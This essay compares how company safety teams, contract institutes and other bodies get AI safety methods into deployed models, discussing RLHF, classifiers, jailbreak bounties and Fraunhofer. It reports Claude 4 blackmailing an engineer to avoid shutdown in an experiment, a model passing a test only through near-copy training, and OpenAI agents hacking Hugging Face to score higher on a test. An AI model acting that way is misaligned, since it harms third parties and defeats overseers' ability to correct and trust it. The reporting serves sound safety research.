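# How AI safety research reaches deployed systems: company teams, contract institutes, government laboratories and spinouts compared

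## What it takes for a safety method to reach a deployed model

AI safety research is the search for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through failures of the systems themselves. Much of it concerns the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants, especially those of frontier developers. These are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some safety researchers work for these companies, and others work in universities, nonprofit institutes, state laboratories or small firms. Economists call the movement of a research result from the organisation that produced it to one that uses it technology transfer. A safety method protects people only once a developer uses it on a model that people use. In AI safety, adoption means regular use of a method in training, testing, releasing or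 monitoring such a model.

The methods fall into two broad families. One is alignment methods, which are meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that such people rate highly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February survey of the evidence, this is the main way developers fine-tune models to be helpful and harmless, although it also teaches some models to flatter their users.

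An assurance method, such as a test, audit or monitor, produces evidence that a system is safe enough. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work), the company's researchers retrained copies for harmful purposes to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. They reported that the altered copies stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability.

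### Five stages

A method's progress towards use runs through roughly five stages:

1. Published: researchers describe the method and report a result.
2. Reproduced at frontier scale: someone gets the same result on a model comparable to the best available.
3. Used once: a developer applies the method while testing a particular release.
4. Built into the pipeline: the developer applies it to model after model as routine.
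5. Made a condition of release: a model that fails does not ship.

Adoption, as defined above, starts at the fourth step. The steps don't always happen in order. A company's own researchers can put a method into the pipeline before publishing it, or without publishing it at all.

Publishing a safety method takes an idea, a small or open-weight model and a modest amount of computing power, so almost any competent group can do it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) screened nearly 2,800 candidate papers from a November 2023 search and kept 383, with output growing since 2016. Ideas are plentiful, but few may have been independently checked. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found independent verification in none of them. The sample is tiny, but even the upper end of the confidence interval, 27.8%,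 would leave most of the literature without independent verification.

Reproducing a result at frontier scale is much harder. It takes the weights of a very large model, or the means to train one, and engineers who know how to run experiments at that size. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities have nothing close to those resources. Open-weight models narrow the gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best of them trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months.

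Skipping this stage is risky, as data filtering shows. Developers filter dangerous material, such as text on biological weapons, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe several research projects in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about such topics. In one of them, filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. Yet an attempt on gpt-oss did not work. They suspect that the details of implementation matter a great deal, but cannot confirm this because developers' documentation often omits how much data they filtered or how much computation they used to do it. A developer that wants to find out for itself may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from scratch.

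For a safety method to be used even once, a developer has to allow its use on an unreleased model in the short period before launch, and has to spare staff to run it and read the results. OpenAI's retraining test on gpt-oss met these conditions. Among the ten most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, Casper and colleagues found that only gpt-oss had documentation reporting such a test.

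To reach a deployed model, a safety method has to work on each new model without its inventor's help, and the developer has to be willing to spend the computing and engineering time it requires. Some methods have met these demands, such as adversarial training, in which the developer collects attacks that made a model misbehave and trains the model to resist them. Nearly every state-of-the-art model goes through it. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records little use in production systems of interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, or of formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model has some safety property. The reasons are mostly practical. The proofs do not scale to large models, and nobody has shown that interpretability is competitive with other ways of evaluating a model, though Anthropic did begin examining model internals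 for signs of "situational awareness" in 2025.

A condition of release requires the authority to delay a product, which engineering cannot supply. By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies on severe AI risks, and nine of them set conditions for halting a deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models. Those conditions are weaker than they look. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. OpenAI's leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind it is unclear which body, if any, could stop a deployment against the wishes of executives. The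 authority to delay a release therefore rests with a few senior people at each company, and with governments where they choose to use it.

### Why a good result may not be usable

A hypothetical research group builds a filter, which is a monitor that also blocks, and tests it on harmful and harmless requests. It catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks ten of the 2,000 harmless ones, or 0.5%, which would be good enough for a respectable paper.

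Now put the filter on a service that handles 100 million requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate:

100,000,000 × 0.005 = 500,000

Suppose a filter blocks half a million legitimate requests every day, and 1,000 of the day's requests are truly harmful. If the filter stops 950 of those, it blocks more than 500 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Human review won't fix this, because checking a single day's mistakes at a minute per request would take over 8,000 hours, or more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts.

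The paper's result is true and the product manager's refusal of the filter is reasonable, but the test was far too small to show whether a developer could use the filter. Reducing wrongful blocks to 5,000 a day would require an error rate of one in 20,000. A test on 2,000 harmless requests would usually show no errors at that rate, or even at four times that rate. Telling a usable filter from an unusable one takes a very large sample of realistic traffic, and the developer is the one that has it.

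In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, Amazon warned the US government that users could get around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access, including its own non-citizen employees, and the company switched the model off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic objected that weaker models had the same flaw, but it also spent the next two weeks training a better filter, according to CIO Dive. The new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, SecurityBrief US reported, but Anthropic warned that it was also more likely to block routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, so a programmer whose request was blocked by mistake would get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

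The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In under three weeks, a new filter had in effect become a condition of release. The filter still produced false positives, but the alternative was now to have no product on sale, and a developer in that position will presumably accept a filter that wrongly blocks many debugging sessions.

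### Four kinds of organisation

Four kinds of organisation try to get safety methods into deployed models. An in-house safety team is a group of researchers who work for a developer on its own models. A contract research institute is a research body outside the universities that earns much of its income from commissioned projects. A government laboratory is a research or testing body that a state owns or mainly funds, such as a US national laboratory or one of the newer AI security institutes. A spinout is a company founded to commercialise research from a university or institute.

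| | Owner | Usual income | Access to models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | The developer | The developer's budget | Widest, including unreleased models | Advises; executives normally decide |
| Contract research institute | Often a nonprofit body, sometimes a state | Commissioned projects, grants, some base funding | Open-weight models; others by agreement | None of its own |
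| Government laboratory | Usually a state | Public money | Open-weight models; others by agreement or under law | Usually advisory, though the state behind it may have legal powers |
| University spinout | Founders and investors, sometimes the university | Investment, then sales | Open-weight models; customers' models under contract | None of its own |

These are typical cases, and real organisations do not always fit them. Outsiders can sometimes get much more access to a model than the table suggests, for instance through embedded assessments, in which they work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Some proposals would also give outsiders a formal role in release by creating independent verification organisations, which would be licensed or designated to check whether a system meets set safety criteria.

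Contract institutes, government laboratories and spinouts depend on developers to adopt their methods, and some developers are better able to do so than others. A firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge is called its absorptive capacity, and it depends on the firm's own research staff. For example, the data filter that worked in several research projects failed on gpt-oss. A company whose employees had never built such a filter would struggle to tell whether the idea was bad or just badly carried out, and might drop the method for the wrong reason. An outside institute may therefore need a strong research team inside the developer, which makes the two less like rivals than they appear in the table.

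The amount and kind of funding also matter. An organisation's funding mix is the division of its income between base funding, competitive grants, philanthropy and industry. Base funding supports an institute's general work and is not tied to a project or client. It can therefore pay for work that no client has ordered, such as repeating someone else's experiment on a larger model. Financial independence is especially important for anyone who evaluates a company's models, and means having no income that the company can grant or withdraw.

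### How anyone can tell

Outsiders learn about adoption from four main sources, none of them very good. The most useful is the system card (or model card), a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests and safeguards. One card can show that the developer used a method once, and if the same test appears in card after card, that is decent evidence that the developer uses it routinely. Technical papers give more detail, but a company can publish a method that it never ships. Public code proves that a tool exists and that others can run it, but not that anyone runs it on a live product. Official and industry reports tend to describe categories of methods rather than what each developer does. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists data filtering as a common type of mitigation without specifying which developers filter data or what they filter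 out.

Much of this process is not public. Some methods use AI to help people judge answers too complex for them to check alone, but the extent to which developers train their most advanced models this way is "not publicly known", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) complain in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that data from monitoring live models mostly stays inside companies. The safety analysis in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) produced a list of hazards but could not rank them by severity and likelihood, because that takes incident histories and monitoring records that developers do not publish. Failures are probably the hardest to learn about, since a company can try an outside method for a month and give up on it without any document mentioning it.

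Nobody seems to have tracked the adoption of a set of safety methods through these stages at each of the leading developers. The closest work is the survey by Casper and colleagues, who read the documentation of the ten most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and looked for five types of safeguard. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, in anything from about a sentence to a dedicated section. One reported tests against tampering. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or techniques for tracing copies after release. Casper and colleagues stress that the lack of a mention does not prove that a company did nothing. Their survey also leaves out closed models such as Anthropic's Claude.

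Other projects measure things close to adoption. Strauss and colleagues counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six universities, which measures publication but not what happens afterward. METR's comparison covers what companies have promised in writing. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators, but only five answered its survey, and it has to assume that what companies report is true. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score companies' disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the drop, but most of the companies scored in both years also declined. Wan, Klyman and colleagues also found that developers often describe their evaluations in too little detail for anyone else to repeat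 them.

Properly measuring which kinds of organisation get their safety methods into deployed models would require a fixed list of methods and a dated record of how far each one got at every developer. Most of that record would have to come from internal files. Until someone compiles it, comparisons between kinds of organisation will rest largely on individual cases and on what companies choose to publish about them.

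## The case for safety teams inside AI companies

Training from human feedback, the standard way of making a chatbot behave, came out of safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind. The filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical weapons came from a safety team at Anthropic. People who favour in-house teams think this is just what anyone should expect, and their argument is short:

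1. Developers have to fit a safety method to each new model before release, because what worked on the last model may fail on the next.
2. Fitting it takes the model's weights, a lot of computing power and a realistic sample of what users ask. Before release, only the developer has all of these.
3. Changing how a company trains or ships a model takes the cooperation of the engineers who do it, and their own colleagues are the likeliest to get it.
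4. What one leading developer does, others copy.

A company's safety team helps users of other companies' models only if those companies adopt its methods, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies heavily on the premise that they will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company publishes its safety methods, talented recruits join because of them, and competitors feel they have to match it. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic.

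Each of these premises has some merit. The failure of data filtering on gpt-oss is a decent reason to think that methods need refitting. The claim about access is mostly true, although open-weight models let outsiders do some of the work and a developer can always give outsiders access. The premise about colleagues is the weakest, because working near the people who ship a model doesn't give safety researchers power over them.

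### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an answer to a safety problem. Programmers cannot write a formula for most of what people want, and a system that pursues a badly written formula may do something its makers do not want. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which proposed learning the goal from people's choices. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict those choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways the model predicted people would prefer. After about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot had learned to do backflips.

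The reward model gives each clip a score, r. The scores imply a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. For a chatbot, people compare answers instead of clips, and the developer usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without that penalty, a model trained to raise its score will produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

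Researchers had used the method to teach a robot to do backflips, and OpenAI's team spent the next few years getting it into a product. In 2019 they tried it on GPT-2, an early language model, and got a summariser that mostly copied sentences from its source because the raters had rewarded copying. In 2020, with larger models and closer supervision of the raters, they produced summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to summaries written by humans. They then applied the method to GPT-3, the company's largest model at the time. Customers tested the resulting models, called InstructGPT, for more than a year before OpenAI made them the default on its paid service for programmers in January 2022.

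OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. For the largest model, training on feedback took less than 2% of the computing used in the original training. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in nearly the same way, in November 2022. The method had gone from a published result to a routine step in about four and a half years. No law or company policy required it for release, but by then no company would have wanted to sell a chatbot without it.

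This history fits the argument for in-house teams well. No university had GPT-3's weights, and the method's inventors worked for the company that did. But customers also loved the method, an advantage most safety methods lack. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on what AI companies publish, points out that this alignment technique made chatbots possible, and that companies spent some of the money they made from chatbots on more capable models. A safety team can easily get a method into a product when it is also the product's main selling point, so a method that costs money and annoys customers would be a much harder test of the argument for in-house teams.

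### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are one such method. These models screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on a whole range of forbidden questions. Anthropic trains the classifiers on large numbers of harmless and harmful examples, which Claude generates from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content.

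Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds of testing. In the first, the company invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to all ten forbidden questions with one universal jailbreak. Some 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype was unsuitable as a product because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

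The team then built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing required by 23.7% and the share of harmless conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that was about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance.

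Machine-written attacks don't adapt as people do. In February 2025 Anthropic put the lighter version online for a week and invited the public to try to break it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real criminal would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in real use it could have patched them.

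In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind running, because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone building a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not have the extra safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the danger threshold can be released only with adequate protection, so the classifiers were close to a condition of release for such models. Deployment came less than four months after publication.

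In 2025 Anthropic called the added expense of its classifiers "minimal", but a year later its researchers wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that refusals and computing overhead had limited the system's "deployment viability". Their new design has two steps. A probe that needs very little computing power monitors Claude's internal calculations during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. The probe can raise false alarms fairly often because each one only leads to the second check, which the user doesn't notice.

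Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computing required. In a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that would mean about 50,000 wrongful refusals, compared with 380,000 at the older rate. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

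The second version is probably the best evidence for in-house teams. The part that uses the least computing power reads calculations inside Claude that outsiders normally never see, and the error rate was measured on a month of real conversations. A university group could have had the idea and tried it on an open-weight model, but it could not have learned whether the system worked well enough to keep in use. Anthropic still had outside help. The attackers in the first trial came through HackerOne, a company that runs such contests, and the UK's AI Safety Institute and two start-ups attacked other prototypes.

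### Teaching Claude Why

Filters catch dangerous requests from users but do little about a model that misbehaves of its own accord, as Claude 4 did in a 2025 experiment. Researchers at Anthropic placed it in a fictional company, gave it access to email and let it discover that an engineer planned to shut it down. It sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away.

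They blame a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chat. That had been enough for models that only chatted, but not for a model that could act through software tools. Human-feedback training still worked in general, but the product had changed, which strongly supports the claim that each generation of models needs safety training fitted to it.

The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, but this cut the rate of misbehaviour on a set of tests only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A small set of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice worked equally well with one twenty-eighth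 of the data. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The advice conversations are preferable because they look nothing like the test. A model trained on near copies of a test may pass it without having learned much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Anthropic has used the newer methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. So the company found a fault in one generation of models and built the fix into the next about six months later, before publishing anything about the fix.

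Adoption does not prove that a method works, though, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. Their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, and a score of zero does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they warn that another company may get different results because details of Anthropic's set-up matter in ways they have not written down. They would still need good rewards in the rest of training, since these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

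In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a more pessimistic account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most obvious idea also failed to generalise, and who found better ones by trying many variants on real models. If most attempts fail, a group that can make many attempts has an advantage. But a company can also adopt a method because it scored well on a test, and learn much later that it had improved the model's behaviour only on that test.

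### When the company passes its own people over

The best-known warning about in-house research comes from the photocopier company Xerox, which opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. Within a few years, PARC's researchers had built a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and a network to connect such machines. Xerox did little with them. Its office computer, the Star, arrived in 1981 at more than $16,000 a workstation and sold poorly. Apple's staff saw PARC's work in 1979, and Apple later brought the idea to the public with the Macintosh. *Fumbling the Future*, a 1988 book by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, recounts the affair.

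The story is a little unfair to Xerox. PARC also developed the laser printer, which Xerox sold very successfully, and the journalist Michael Hiltzik argued in *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) that this alone repaid the cost of the laboratory many times over. But the laser printer suited the business Xerox already had, because it is closely related to the photocopier. Xerox passed over the inventions that would have needed a new business.

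Safety teams at AI companies are closer to the product than PARC ever was, since they work on the models that the company sells. Still, the pattern is uncomfortably similar, because the methods that reached products also suited the business. Human feedback made chatbots better, and the classifiers let Anthropic sell a model that it would otherwise have held back under its own policy. A method that only made a model safer and slower would have fewer supporters.

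OpenAI's Superalignment team is a closer precedent. In July 2023 the company announced that this team would work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, were to lead the team, which was promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. OpenAI seems not to have kept it. People familiar with the team told the press that it had never received anything like the promised share. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

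OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after announcing it, and said that its members would carry on within other research groups. Perhaps some did. The team had every advantage described in the argument for in-house work, including famous leaders, access to the best models and a public pledge of resources, but it had no way to make the company honour the pledge. Leike took his expertise to a competitor, Anthropic, where he worked on *Teaching Claude Why*.

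### The departures of 2026

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 revived the complaint. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not on a safety team. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, rather than fake, since researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would otherwise get there first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

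David Robinson's case bears more directly on safety work. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he resigned in October with an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company's culture of sprinting from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to run with the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, though nobody has reported a link between the dismissals and his resignation.

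Both men argued that competition sets the timetable and safety work has to fit into whatever time is left. Neither complained that insiders lack access to models. Steven Adler, who used to do safety research at OpenAI, had made the same argument a year earlier. In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast by Frazier and Adler, he said that no AI company has the safety practices it would choose if it had no competitors close behind. If he is right, a more talented safety team won't help much, because the limit is how much delay the company will tolerate.

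On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If all of a company's safety researchers followed this advice, the company would have nobody to build the next classifier, and perhaps nobody able to judge a method that an outsider brought to it. The case for leaving is strongest where the company ignores its safety staff anyway. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that this happens, though the classifiers suggest that it does not always happen.

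### Findings that stay inside

A method that a company keeps to itself can protect only that company's users. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most work relevant to human extinction does get published, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Adler had met resistance in several projects. The Financial Times reported a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on generative AI papers that the company considers strategic. Two people at Anthropic described a freer policy, under which researchers weigh the value of publishing against the effort.

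The essay suggests that some companies may be hoarding research, for instance to stay ahead of future regulation or to avoid awkward questions about why they don't use an expensive method they have discovered. It also says that most unpublished work probably has more ordinary explanations: writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have, and some findings would help attackers. The reason makes little difference to users of another company's chatbot. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on publication, because competitors can't copy methods they haven't seen. PARC did better in this respect than a secretive AI company would, because Apple was able to visit and see its work.

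Published reports have a related weakness. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He gave this as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) seized on the admission.

### What the companies answer

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. In July 2026 some of its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI can cite this pause as evidence that it will stop when something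 goes badly wrong, but Robinson could fairly reply that this is the trial and error he was complaining about.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, when a company might be expected to avoid such news. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Superalignment was promised this kind of resource but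 apparently never got it.

The delay does very little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run is on hold.

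Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's promises, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If the company kept this up, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

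A safety team can benefit from six more weeks before a training run starts even if dangerous AI arrives no later, so these estimates don't measure what matters for adoption. The team needs time to prepare and test better training data, and Anthropic's last big repair took about six months, from one generation of models to the next. Six weeks and 100 extra people could make a real difference to that work. Whether they did should become clearer when Anthropic publishes its tests of the new model, though the company will choose what to include.

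Nobody outside Anthropic could have ordered the delay or could stop the company from cutting the next one short. In September 2026, Adler told Fortune that an earlier slowdown at Anthropic was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In his November essay, Amodei proposes something similar, a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block a release. This suggests that he doesn't think safety teams inside companies are enough.

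## The case for independent institutes that work by contract

OpenAI could dissolve its Superalignment team because it employed everyone on it, but it can only stop giving work to an outside institute. An institute with several clients can also apply what it learns at one developer to the next, so users of the second company's models don't have to wait for that company to copy the first. Its staff can stay together between projects and get better at one kind of problem, while a company may move its researchers to work on the next launch. An institute that doesn't sell chatbots also has less to lose by publishing unfavorable results about them.

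Most of this argument for contract research institutes comes from ordinary industry. The main model is Germany's Fraunhofer Society, a nonprofit founded in 1949 that does applied research for companies. As of April 2026, Fraunhofer had more than 30,000 employees at 74 institutes and research units. It earned €966 million from industry in 2025, and the rest of its contract research funding came from public projects and a base grant from the state. According to the OECD, each institute has its own speciality, such as materials or manufacturing, and manages its own budget.

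### How a contract moves a method

A company usually comes to Fraunhofer with a fairly definite problem and a deadline. The first consultation is free and covers what the project should achieve, how long it should take and what it might cost. Fraunhofer starts charging only after both sides have signed an agreement. At Fraunhofer IWM, the institute for the mechanics of materials, staff also agree with the client beforehand on the form of the results, then check the work against milestones and costs.

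A contract deals with a common reason why good results go unused. The test of the hypothetical filter described earlier was too small to show whether a developer could use it. If a developer had commissioned the filter, the developer would have had a reason to state the error rate it needed at the start and to supply realistic traffic for the test. A contract doesn't make such a filter easier to build, but the researchers learn what would count as success before they spend a year working towards a different goal.

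During the project, the client shares data and know-how that outsiders normally lack. To be able to work for competing firms, Fraunhofer gives confidential information only to the staff who need it and sets up closed-off laboratories where necessary. Some competitors come to an institute together for research that is too early-stage to give any of them an advantage.

At handover the client gets the prototypes and the rights it needs to use any inventions Fraunhofer made during the project. These rights can be exclusive, but only for the application covered by the contract. Fraunhofer remains free to develop its know-how for other purposes, so one client's project can help the next client. It will also train the client's staff after launch. Many relationships start with a small project, and Fraunhofer cites its many repeat orders as evidence that clients are satisfied. Fraunhofer has an interest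 in saying so, but companies do not usually keep paying for research they can't use.

Some of these terms would suit AI safety badly. Exclusive rights make sense for a gearbox, but if one developer had exclusive rights to a good jailbreak filter, other companies' users would be left without its protection. Fraunhofer also promises its clients secrecy. It names them only with their consent and edits project reports so that readers cannot identify them. An AI institute that copied these terms would publish no more than an in-house team does. Fraunhofer's success is therefore not evidence that an outside institute will publish what a company would not. That depends on the terms the institute can negotiate.

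### What the contracts did for German firms

It is hard to establish whether Fraunhofer's clients get much for their money, because firms that hire researchers may be the ones that would have grown anyway. The most serious attempt, *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2019), linked Fraunhofer's confidential records of its contracts with German firms from 1997 to 2014 to the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which collects information on the performance and innovation of a large panel of companies.

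The standard way to correct this kind of selection bias is to use an instrument, something that leads some firms to take up contracts but has no other effect on their sales. Convincing instruments are rare, so the economists used a technique, published by Arthur Lewbel in 2012, that constructs one from the data. It relies on contract spending varying more among some firms than among others.

Suppose spending varies more among large firms than among small ones, and that good management raises both spending and growth. The covariance of spending and growth, which measures how far they move together, then has two parts. One is the true effect of the contracts, which adds more to the covariance where spending varies more. The other is the distortion from good management. If the distortion is the same size in both groups, subtracting one group from the other removes it:

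effect = (covariance in large firms − covariance in small firms) / (variance in large firms − variance in small firms)

Suppose the variance of spending is 1 among small firms and 3 among large ones, and the covariances are 1.5 and 2.5. Dividing covariance by variance gives a naive estimate of 1.5 for small firms and 0.83 for large ones. The formula gives (2.5 − 1.5) / (3 − 1), or 0.5, so most of the apparent benefit to small firms came from good management. This is right only if the distortion is equal in the two groups, which nobody can check directly.

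With this technique, Comin and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in the size of a firm's Fraunhofer contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the gains added up to 18% in sales and 12% in productivity. The gains were larger for firms that worked with Fraunhofer more often. Contracts to create technology also had a stronger effect than contracts to implement existing technology.

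That last result suggests that institutes are worth more when they invent something with a client than when they perfect a method and install it for one client after another. This may be because joint invention changes the client. In a summary of the research for VoxEU, an economics website, the economists reported that firms which spent more on Fraunhofer went on to employ a larger share of graduates, who make up much of a firm's absorptive capacity. But firms that order new technology may also simply be more ambitious, and the statistics may not have fully corrected for this.

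The exact numbers are unreliable. For a firm with €50 million in sales and €100,000 in Fraunhofer contracts, the main estimate implies that another €1,000 of research would add about €650,000 to sales, which is absurd. A separate calculation in the VoxEU summary puts the return at about €13 of sales per euro, or €13,000 for the same €1,000. The estimates for the whole economy also disagree. In the summary, €680 million of contracts a year brought Germany €2.2 billion in added value. In the 2019 version, doubling those contracts would raise German productivity by 0.55%, or about €17 billion in an economy of roughly €3.1 trillion.

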